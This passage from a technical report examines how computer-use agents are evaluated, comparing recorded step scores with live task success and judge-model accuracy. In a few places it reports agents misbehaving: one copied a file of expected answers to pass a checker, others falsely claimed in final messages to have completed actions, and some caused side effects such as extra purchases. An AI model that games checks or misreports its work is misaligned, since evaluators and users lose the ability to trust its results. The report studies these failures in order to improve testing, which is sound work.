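| Reinforcement learning added, large penalty | 49.8% | 20.0% (23) |

The step scores of the three supervised versions are within five recorded steps of each other, but the version with the highest step score finishes the fewest live tasks, fewer than half as many as the best version.

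The step score predicts success better for the last three versions, where it correctly ranks the version with the small penalty first. But this result depends on using phone recordings to predict success on phones. On the website recordings in MM-Mind2Web-v2, the version with no penalty scored highest of the three, at 43.8%, while the version with the small penalty scored 42.7%. Recordings should therefore resemble the live tasks as closely as possible.

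A strong correlation between step scores and task success among existing models may disappear once developers train on the step score. Among models that different teams built for different purposes, more capable models tend to match more recorded steps and finish more tasks. But training that rewards matches can also raise the step score by teaching the agent the demonstrator's habits or the answer key's errors, which doesn't help it finish tasks.

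### Agents with similar step scores

Step scores also predict task success poorly among separately developed models whose step scores are close together. *GUI-Libra* reports AndroidWorld scores and AndroidControl-v2 step scores for 13 agents that each use a single model. In the AndroidControl-v2 tests, the agents received only the overall goal as the instruction. The Pearson correlation between the two scores is 0.87 across all 13 agents, but only 0.14 across the five with step scores between 54% and 60%.

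Comparing every possible pair of the 13 agents shows how often the one with the higher step score also finished more tasks:

| Difference in step score | Pairs | Same order live | Opposite order | Tied live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 points | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| More than 5, up to 10 points | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| More than 10 points | 35 | 34 | 0 | 1 |

When the gap was 5 points or less, the step score put 64% of pairs in the right order, not much better than chance. It put no pair in the wrong order when the gap exceeded 10 points.

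A simple model explains this pattern. Suppose live success rises along a straight line with slope *b*, and agents scatter around that line with a standard deviation of *σ*. If two agents' step scores differ by *Δ*, the chance that the higher scorer also does better live is

$$P(\text{same order}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b\,\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For these 13 agents, *b* is about 1.15 and *σ* is about 6.2 points. The formula gives a 60% chance for a gap of 2 points, 74% for 5 points and 91% for 10 points. Adding very weak or very strong agents to the comparison can raise the overall correlation without changing these chances.

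GUI-Libra-3B gets 57.3% of recorded steps right, compared with 49.3% for Qwen3-VL-4B, but the two finish about the same number of live tasks, 29 (25.2%) and 31 (27.0%). GUI-Libra-3B also narrowly beats the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B on steps, which gets 56.5% right, but the larger model finishes 37 live tasks. Even a difference of eight tasks could be chance in a test of this size.

The difference between GUI-Libra-3B and a two-model agent is harder to attribute to chance. In the two-model agent, GPT-4o chooses the action and UGround finds the target on the screen. It gets 57.0% of recorded steps right, one step fewer than GUI-Libra-3B, but finishes 49 live tasks to GUI-Libra-3B's 29. With GPT-5-mini in place of GPT-4o, the agent gets 52.8% of steps right and finishes 40.9% of tasks. GUI-Libra-7B gets more steps right (59.3%) but finishes fewer tasks (29.6%). The GPT models may be better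 at recovering from mistakes, which recorded screens do not test.

The software around a model can also change its live results. Adding a module that summarises each step raised Qwen3-VL-4B's success on AndroidWorld from 27.0% to 36.5%. If an evaluator tests the model offline without the summaries and then deploys it with them, the step score describes a different agent from the one deployed.

A model can lead by more than 10 points on step score and still finish fewer tasks in a live test. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gets 48.0% of steps right on the MM-Mind2Web-v2 recordings, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B gets 34.7%. But on WebArena-Lite-v2, a live test on locally hosted websites, the Qwen model finishes 15.6% of tasks and UI-TARS finishes 20.8%. The paper took both live figures from other researchers' work, so differences in prompts or software may have contributed to the reversal.

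### Noise in the live scores

Some of the disagreement comes from sampling error in the live tests. For an agent that finishes 30% of 115 tasks, the standard error of the success rate is about 4 percentage points, so a step score could not predict the result exactly even if it measured the agent's ability perfectly.

Wang and colleagues also found that an agent may finish different tasks from run to run. They ran OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B 16 times with a 50-step limit, always having it choose its most likely output. The starting screens differed only in small details such as the date. The agent finished about 20% of tasks in a single run, but 38.6% at least once across the 16 runs.

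An agent's result on the same task can vary between live runs. For example, an agent asked to reopen a closed browser tab sometimes uses a keyboard shortcut and sometimes takes a longer route through the history menu. Network delays and CAPTCHAs can also change the result. Averaging several live runs reduces this noise and shows more accurately how well the step score predicts success. Repeating the offline test would not help, because the noise is in the live results.

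### From full matches to finished tasks

The share of recordings that an agent fully matches might seem a better predictor than the step success rate. Zeng and colleagues report all three measures for three agents in Chinese phone apps:

| Agent | Recorded steps matched | Recordings fully matched | Live tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 40.5% | 44.4% |
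| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 47.4% | 54.1% |

All three measures rank the agents in the same order, but UItron-7B's lead over UI-TARS falls from 11.2 points in full matches to 5.5 points in the live test, or about five of the 86 tasks. The UItron agents had extra training before the live test, so only the scores in the UI-TARS row clearly come from the same model.

The increase from offline score to live success varies too much to convert one to the other with a fixed ratio. Live success was 1.3 times the full-match rate for UI-TARS, while the agent in Sager and colleagues' survey tripled its score, from 12% offline to 36% live. Applying the survey's ratio to UI-TARS would predict 88% live success, more than twice the actual figure. The ratio depends on how many other routes the tasks allow and how easily the agent can undo a mistake, both of which vary between benchmarks.

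The agents in these tables finished at most 54% of their live tasks, while the best agents had scored above 85% on OSWorld-Verified by July 2026. Step scores may predict task success less well for such strong agents. They make fewer real mistakes, so a larger share of their mismatches probably comes from valid alternatives and errors in the answer key. A higher step score could then mainly mean that an agent acts more like the demonstrator.

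## Measuring end-to-end task success and relating it to deployed use

Live testing needs no reference actions, but evaluators still need a way to decide whether the agent finished each task. For the invoice task, a program can check for the renamed file and the sent message, a person can watch a recording of the attempt, or a judge model can review the screenshots and actions. All three methods produce errors, and these can change which agent scores higher.

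### Programs that check the final state

A checking program tests conditions written in advance, so it can reject a good result that its author did not foresee. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens by having experts label 1,302 attempts by four models at tasks from five web benchmarks. The benchmarks' own programs passed only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts accepted. When a program passed an attempt, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time. In one WebArena task, the program required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

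The wrong rejections hurt some agents more than others. These are the success rates on WebArena tasks according to the experts, the checking programs and a judge model:

| Agent | Experts | Programs | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL. The programs and the judge model both scored GPT-4o lower than Qwen2.5-VL, even though the programs were too strict and the judge model was too lenient.

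Newer benchmarks still mis-score some attempts. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. In 16 of them the agent had succeeded, and in another 7 the task itself was broken, so 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. One desktop task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The audit found no wrong verdicts among 24 attempts from WorkArena, a benchmark of office software tasks, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate as high as 14%.

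On OSWorld, the checkers had wrongly rejected 8 of the 57 audited attempts, or 14%. If the same share of an agent's reported failures were wrong rejections, an agent with a reported success rate of 60% would have a true rate of about 66%. For an agent at 85%, the correction would be only two points. It could be larger, though, because a strong agent has fewer real failures, so wrong rejections may make up a larger share of its reported ones.

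The audit covered only failures, so it could not detect false passes. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, tested for those at Scale AI, which builds training tasks for computer-use agents. They had coding models write 603 checking programs, all of which gave full marks to a correct reference answer. For 38 tasks, they then changed the most important number in the correct document. None of the 38 programs failed the altered version. The score stayed at 1.0 in 25 cases. The other 13 programs detected the wrong number but averaged it with so many other items that the score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

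This rate may not apply to public benchmarks, where people often write the checkers, but the test takes little effort and works on any checker. For the invoice task, an evaluator could prepare four bad outcomes: the file keeps its old name, the message goes to another contact, the wrong file is attached, or Dana gets the message twice. A program that checks only for a message to Dana with an attachment would pass three of the four.

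A program that inspects only the final state also can't detect how the agent reached it. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that had to write two financial risk reports. It found the file with the expected answers, copied them, and passed.

### People and judge models

Human judgment is the usual standard for checking the other two methods, but people don't always agree. When Lù and colleagues had a second expert label one agent's WebArena attempts, the two experts agreed on 89.3% of them. People may also miss what a recording doesn't show, such as a mail server rejecting a message after the screen displays "Sent". Lù and colleagues therefore let their experts inspect the websites directly when the screenshots were not enough.

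The same study tested 12 judge models. None had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge marked as successful had failed. Some judges accepted whatever the agent wrote. In one case, an agent wrote that it had applied a search filter when it had not, and the judge repeated the error. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal, and the judge counted it as bought although the agent had only put it in the cart.

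Judges can also give credit for content missing from their input. Shi and colleagues gave a judge model a financial memo they knew to be correct, but their software had removed the charts. The judge marked the chart items as correct, although its response included a note that it could not verify them, and gave the memo 0.5 overall. With the charts restored, the score rose to 0.98. Their judge also gave scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175 to three identical copies of another output.

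Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tried to improve judging by choosing what the judge reads. Their method, WebJudge, first lists the requirements in the user's instruction, then rates each screenshot for relevance and keeps those that matter to the task. A model reads the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded. WebJudge leaves out the agent's reasoning and final message, because final messages often contained false claims.

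Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Reported success rates for several agents were near 90% on an older test, WebVoyager, but many of its tasks were easy. An agent that could only search Google and open a result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. People labelled every attempt by six agents on Online-Mind2Web. WebJudge, using o4-mini, agreed with them on 85.7% of attempts, and its success rates differed from those based on human labels by 3.8 percentage points on average.

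These averages hide a difference between the two best agents. The agreement rate gives the total number of errors on the 300 tasks, and the gap in success rates gives the difference between false fails and false passes, so both can be worked out:

| | OpenAI's Operator | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate according to people | 61.3% | 56.3% |
| Success rate according to WebJudge | 58.3% | 47.3% |
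| Agreement with people | 83.7% | 82.3% |
| False passes | 20 | 13 |
| False fails | 29 | 40 |

WebJudge was about equally accurate on both agents, yet it widened Operator's lead from 5 points to 11. Rerunning the judge would not reveal this discrepancy, because the results vary little between runs. Across three runs of a GPT-4o version, the standard deviation of each agent's success rate averaged only 1.1 points.

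Long attempts are harder to judge. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several judges in *GUIDE*, using 932 attempts at tasks on an e-commerce platform. WebJudge was right on 92.9% of attempts with fewer than 10 steps, but only 75.0% of those with 50 to 80. The percentages are consistent with 44 attempts in the longest group, 8 of them successful. On those counts, a judge that always answered "failed" would have been right 36 times, compared with 33 for WebJudge. GUIDE, which judges each subtask of an attempt before giving a final verdict, was right 41 times.

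GUIDE's last stage is a model that weighs the subtask verdicts. Replacing it with a rule that failed any attempt with an imperfect subtask lowered recall from 93.6% to 69.3%, because agents often recover from a failed subtask. An evaluator who judges each step of a live attempt shouldn't require every step to be right before passing the task.

### What makes a judge useful

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connects a judge's accuracy to what evaluators and developers use it for. Its test, MobileJudgeBench, has 931 attempts by four agents at 289 phone tasks in 59 apps. Two to four graduate students labelled each attempt and discussed any disagreement. They accepted 492 of the attempts.

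The researchers combined six judging methods with each of five models. Five methods came from earlier benchmarks, and the sixth was a plain prompt containing the task, the actions and 48 small screenshots spread evenly over the attempt. The table gives the accuracy of all 30 combinations.

| Model | Plain prompt | SPA-Bench | AgentRewardBench | AndroidArena (mainly text) | A3, by sub-goal | A3, last screen only |
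|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9% | 89.8% | 89.3% | 87.7% | 83.7% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.8% | 90.6% | 82.8% | 88.2% | 78.1% | 76.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.0% | 84.7% | 87.2% | 79.0% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 85.7% | 80.1% | 84.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 81.5% |
| GLM-4.6V | 84.9% | 82.2% | 86.1% | 83.9% | 81.9% | 78.1% |

The plain prompt was the most accurate method with three of the five models, and no other method was significantly more accurate than it in any of 25 comparisons. With GPT-5-mini, the plain prompt used about 3,500 tokens per attempt, compared with 21,900 for the SPA-Bench method. Showing the judge 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points.

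The researchers then checked how well each of the 30 judges ranked agents. They computed success rates for 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, once from the judge's verdicts and once from human verdicts. They correlated each measure of judge quality with how well the judge ranked the combinations and how far its success rates were from the human-based rates. One of these measures, balanced accuracy, is the average of the judge's accuracy on real successes and its accuracy on real failures.

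| Measure of the judge's quality | Correlation with correct ranking | Correlation with error in success rates |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.90 | −0.72 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | −0.77 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.87 | −0.79 |
| Recall | 0.74 | −0.33 |
| Precision | 0.00 | −0.22 |

Precision does not predict how well a judge ranks agents here. One likely reason is that a judge can achieve high precision by passing only the most obvious successes, which hides differences between agents. Such strictness can also make success rates less accurate, as it does with WebJudge. On the AgentRewardBench attempts, WebJudge has a precision of 82.0% with o4-mini and 73.7% with GPT-4o, but its success rates are off by an average of 10.5 points with o4-mini and 5.9 with GPT-4o.

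The correlations may be somewhat high because they come from the same 931 attempts the researchers used to measure the judges' quality. Precision also depends on how often agents succeed, which was about half the time in this dataset. When the researchers picked the best judge on five of the source benchmarks and tried it on the sixth, it was on average only 2.2 points less accurate than the best judge there.

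Judge models also differ in whether they tend to fail successful attempts or pass unsuccessful ones. The researchers looked at attempts that at least four of the five borrowed methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, there were 48 such attempts, and 30 were false fails, often because the judge relied on the last screen and missed that the agent had finished earlier. With Qwen, there were 78, and 71 were false passes. Qwen often overlooked a condition, such as finding the nearest car park, or accepted a half-finished task.

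With the plain prompt on AndroidWorld tasks, however, GPT-5-mini made more false passes than false fails, with 86.9% precision and 93.6% recall. A judge's strictness depends on the prompt as well as the model, so an evaluator needs to check the combination they plan to use.

In the last experiment, Wang and colleagues used judges to train agents. They trained a version of UI-TARS-7B four times on the easier AndroidWorld tasks, changing only the method for deciding whether an attempt earned a reward. Three of the runs used the plain prompt with different judge models.

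| Source of the reward | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Best success, easy tasks | Success, all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's checking program | 94.6% | 98.6% | 87.2% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 93.6% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 75.6% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen | 88.8% | 80.2% | 93.6% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

More accurate rewards produced better agents, but the comparison covered only four reward sources. One of them, AndroidWorld's program, also scored the finished agents, which gave an advantage to the agent trained on its verdicts. The comparison between GPT-5.2 and Qwen suggests that false passes do more harm in training than false fails, since they reward the agent for failing. That evidence is even weaker, because the final versions of the two agents, unlike their best versions, tied on the full set of tasks.

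A developer can adjust strictness by changing how many judging methods must accept an attempt for it to pass. With GPT-5-mini, requiring three of the six methods gave a precision of 90.0% and a recall of 93.3%. Requiring five raised precision to 95.1% but lowered recall to 67.4%. The first setting is better for comparing agents, and the second may be better for training.

### One agent with two success rates

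The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than the choice of agent. On Online-Mind2Web, GUI-Libra-8B completed 19.3% of tasks according to o4-mini and 36.7% according to WebJudge-7B, a difference of 52 tasks out of 300. The judge also changed the ranking. A two-model agent built on GPT-5 scored higher than GUI-Libra-8B with o4-mini as the judge (26.0% to 19.3%) but lower with WebJudge-7B (33.3% to 36.7%).

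In the tests by Xue and colleagues, WebJudge with o4-mini and WebJudge-7B never differed by more than two points. In those tests, the 7-billion-parameter model only picked out screenshots, and a larger model gave the verdict. If the small model also gave the verdicts on GUI-Libra-8B, that could explain the gap between the two judges' scores. Their average is 28.0%, but it may be no closer to the truth than either score. Having people label about 50 of the attempts on which the judges disagree would show which judge is more accurate.

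### Partial credit and completed tasks

A developer learns little from all-or-nothing scores on long tasks, so some benchmarks also give partial credit. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks and checks the final state of each against an average of about 27 checkpoints. Programs do most of the checking, and judge models contribute 11.5% of the total score. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tests an agent on these tasks, defines partial accuracy as the average score over all tasks and binary accuracy as the share of tasks with a full score.

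In the benchmark's June 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 54.8% partial credit and 20.6% of tasks completed. The completed tasks account for 20.6 of the 54.8 points, so it averaged 43% on the tasks it did not complete. The same model scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, whose tasks are much shorter. Later models such as Claude Opus 5 may well do better on both benchmarks.

The gap between the share of conditions an agent meets and the share of tasks it completes grows with the length of the task. *MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for UI-TARS-1.5-7B on Chinese phone apps. On basic tasks of about six steps, the agent met 64.8% of the conditions and completed 61.0% of the tasks. On tasks of at least 20 steps, it met 45.3% of the conditions and completed 15.0% of the tasks.

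Partial credit can show that an agent is improving before it completes many tasks, but it can also reward harmful results. Suppose the invoice task has four equal checkpoints: the agent renamed the file correctly, sent a message, attached the right file, and used the right address. An agent that renames the file correctly but emails it to a stranger scores 75%. An agent that does nothing scores 0%, though most users would prefer it. Shi and colleagues recommend grading the essential facts strictly pass or fail and giving partial credit only for the rest.

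Some checkers are all-or-nothing even in a benchmark that gives partial credit. Shi and colleagues found that one OSWorld 2.0 task involves reading emails and filling in a checklist from ten files, but its checker makes a single comparison with a reference file. A leading model scored 0 on the task, and two weaker models scored 1.

Scores on the same benchmark may also come from different set-ups. The agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* can run text commands on the test machine, while most of the official agents only click and type. The model behind the agent, Qwen3.7-plus, also plays the simulated user and acts as the judge where a task needs one. An evaluator should check the agents' tools, the step limit and the judge before comparing two scores.

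### From test tasks to daily use

Neither step scores nor live test scores give the success rate that users will see, because users have different tasks and their devices behave less predictably. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of unpredictable behavior by adding disturbances to their basic phone tasks. At each step there was a 20% chance that the phone would repeat the agent's action, ignore it, load slowly or show a pop-up.

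| Agent | No disturbance | All disturbances | Pop-ups only |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 61.0% | 56.8% | 41.6% |
| Mobile-Agent-V2 | 46.5% | 37.4% | 15.6% |
| M3A | 40.7% | 16.5% | 3.9% |

UI-TARS-1.5 did about as well with repeated, ignored or slow actions as without them, so pop-ups caused nearly all of its drop in task success. M3A lost more than half of its successes overall. A recorded test would show neither result unless the recordings happened to include pop-ups.

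The mix of tasks can matter even more. UI-TARS-1.5 completed 61.0% of basic tasks, 41.8% of similar tasks in less popular apps, 38.3% of tasks that required exploring the app, and 15.0% of long tasks. If a company's work were 50% basic tasks, 30% tasks in less popular apps, 10% exploration tasks, and 10% long tasks, the expected success rate would be about 48%. An evaluator can make this estimate before deployment by sorting a few hundred real requests into these four groups.

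Agents often fail for reasons that a component score for click coordinates can't measure. Among the 122 genuine failures in their audit, Dong and colleagues found that poor planning and a failure to check results were much more common than errors in carrying out actions. *OSWorld 2.0* describes agents that handle individual actions well but forget conditions, miss messages that arrive during the task and guess when they should ask the user. The best agents devoted less than 7% of their effort to finding and fixing their own mistakes.

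An agent can also complete the task but cause damage along the way, for example by buying extra products. Lù and colleagues had their experts mark such side effects and asked a GPT-4o-mini judge to do the same. The judge's precision was 7.2% at best. The figures are consistent with 72 of the 1,106 attempts having side effects, or 6.5%, so the judge's precision was barely better than that of picking attempts at random. A more reliable method is to have a program compare the machine's state before and after each attempt. In the invoice task, one file should have a new name, the outbox should contain one new message, and the rest of the user's data should be unchanged.

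Rare damage is easy to miss in testing. If an agent sends a message to the wrong person once in 50 tasks, a test of 100 tasks has a 13% chance of not showing it (0.98¹⁰⁰). At 1,000 tasks a day, the same agent would make about 20 such mistakes each day.

People care about how an agent works as well as whether it succeeds. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people gave their own tasks to two unnamed agents on identical cloud computers and chose the better one. Their 2,201 votes produced a ranking of 12 agents that differs from OSWorld's. Correctness influenced the votes most, but people also favoured agents that corrected their mistakes and asked sensible questions.

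Users judged UI-TARS-1.5 correct on 49.9% of tasks and Operator on 37.4%, but the agents' ratings, 1092 and 1064, imply that people would prefer UI-TARS-1.5 to Operator only 54% of the time. These votes are closer to real use than a fixed benchmark is, but most participants were paid, and they used borrowed computers, where a mistake had no consequences for them.

The e-commerce data in *GUIDE* come from a working business platform. Agents succeeded in 37.0% of the attempts in these data, and the success rate fell from 39.4% for the shortest attempts to 18.2% for the longest. An annotator decided what counted as success, so these rates don't measure whether a merchant could use the results.

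### A procedure for testing each version

A team that maintains an agent like the one in the invoice task could combine the two kinds of test as follows.

| When | Test | What the team looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Every build | Component scores on 1,000 recorded steps | A sudden drop in one part, such as location |
| Every release candidate | 100 live tasks, three runs each | Task success, consistency and side effects |
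| Every release candidate | People review a sample of the verdicts | Errors by the checker or judge |
| Every release | Step scores and live results side by side | Whether they still rise together |
| After release | Users confirm the result of some tasks | Whether the test tasks resemble real ones |

The team runs the recorded test on every build because it is quick and shows what has broken. The build fails if, for example, any component's score drops by more than three points. A build that passes is ready for live testing, but the recorded score alone isn't enough reason to release it.

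The 100 live tasks should match the mix of work that users do and include some pop-ups. Each run should start from a fresh copy of the machine, because leftovers from an earlier run can make a task easier or impossible. The team should also keep these tasks out of training.

Suppose the candidate completes 70 of the 100 tasks in its first run. The Wilson interval, which Dong and colleagues also use, shows how precise this is. With success rate *p*, *n* tasks and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

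$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If the candidate version completes 70 of 100 tasks, the 95% interval for its success rate is 60% to 78%. If the current version completed 69 of the same tasks, the one-point gain is very weak evidence that the candidate is better. The team should look at which tasks changed. Suppose the candidate completed nine tasks that the current version failed, and failed eight that the current version completed. The 95% interval for the gain is then about −7 to +9 points, and those eight failures are worth reading one by one. With this much change between versions, the team would need roughly 360 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of six points.

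Three runs of the candidate might give these results:

| Successful runs out of three | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 0 | 18 |

The average success rate is 71%, but the agent completed 60% of tasks in every run and 82% in at least one run. A user who runs the same report every week cares most about the 60%. The 82% matters only if somebody can recognise a failed attempt and start again without harm. Repeating the same tasks adds less precision than adding new ones. The margin of error for the average is about 9 points with one run of 100 tasks, 8 points with three runs of those tasks, and 5 points with one run of 300 different tasks.

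Next, people review some of the verdicts. The three runs produced 214 passes and 86 fails. Suppose the reviewers check all the fails and a random 60 of the passes, and find nine wrong fails and two wrong passes. Two in 60 suggests about seven wrong passes among the 214, so the corrected success rate is (214 − 7 + 9) / 300, or 72%. The true number of wrong passes could plausibly be from 2 to 24. If any wrong pass involved a serious mistake, such as a message to the wrong person, the team should fix the checker and review the remaining passes before releasing the agent.

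The team then compares the step scores with the live results over several releases:

| Release | Step success rate | Live task success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 53% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 64% |
| 4 (current) | 81% | 70% |
| Candidate | 85% | 71% |

Over the first four releases, task success rose by about 1.9 points for each extra point of step success. At that rate, the candidate's 85% step success would predict about 78% task success, seven points more than the live test found. The live result has a standard error of about four points, so the gap could be chance, but it is large enough to investigate. The agent may have learned the demonstrators' habits, or it may be failing on screens that the recordings don't contain. The team can take screens from the failed live attempts, have people mark the valid actions on each, and add them to the recorded test. Until the two measures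 rise together again, the team should use only the live results to decide whether to release a new version.

After release, the team can ask users whether a random sample of their tasks succeeded. If users say that 110 of 200 did, the interval is 48% to 62%, clearly below the 71% from the live test. The team should then read the failed requests, check whether users are applying a stricter standard than the checker does, and replace some of the 100 test tasks with ones that resemble what users ask for. It then has to run the current version on the new set as well, because success rates on the old and new sets aren't comparable.
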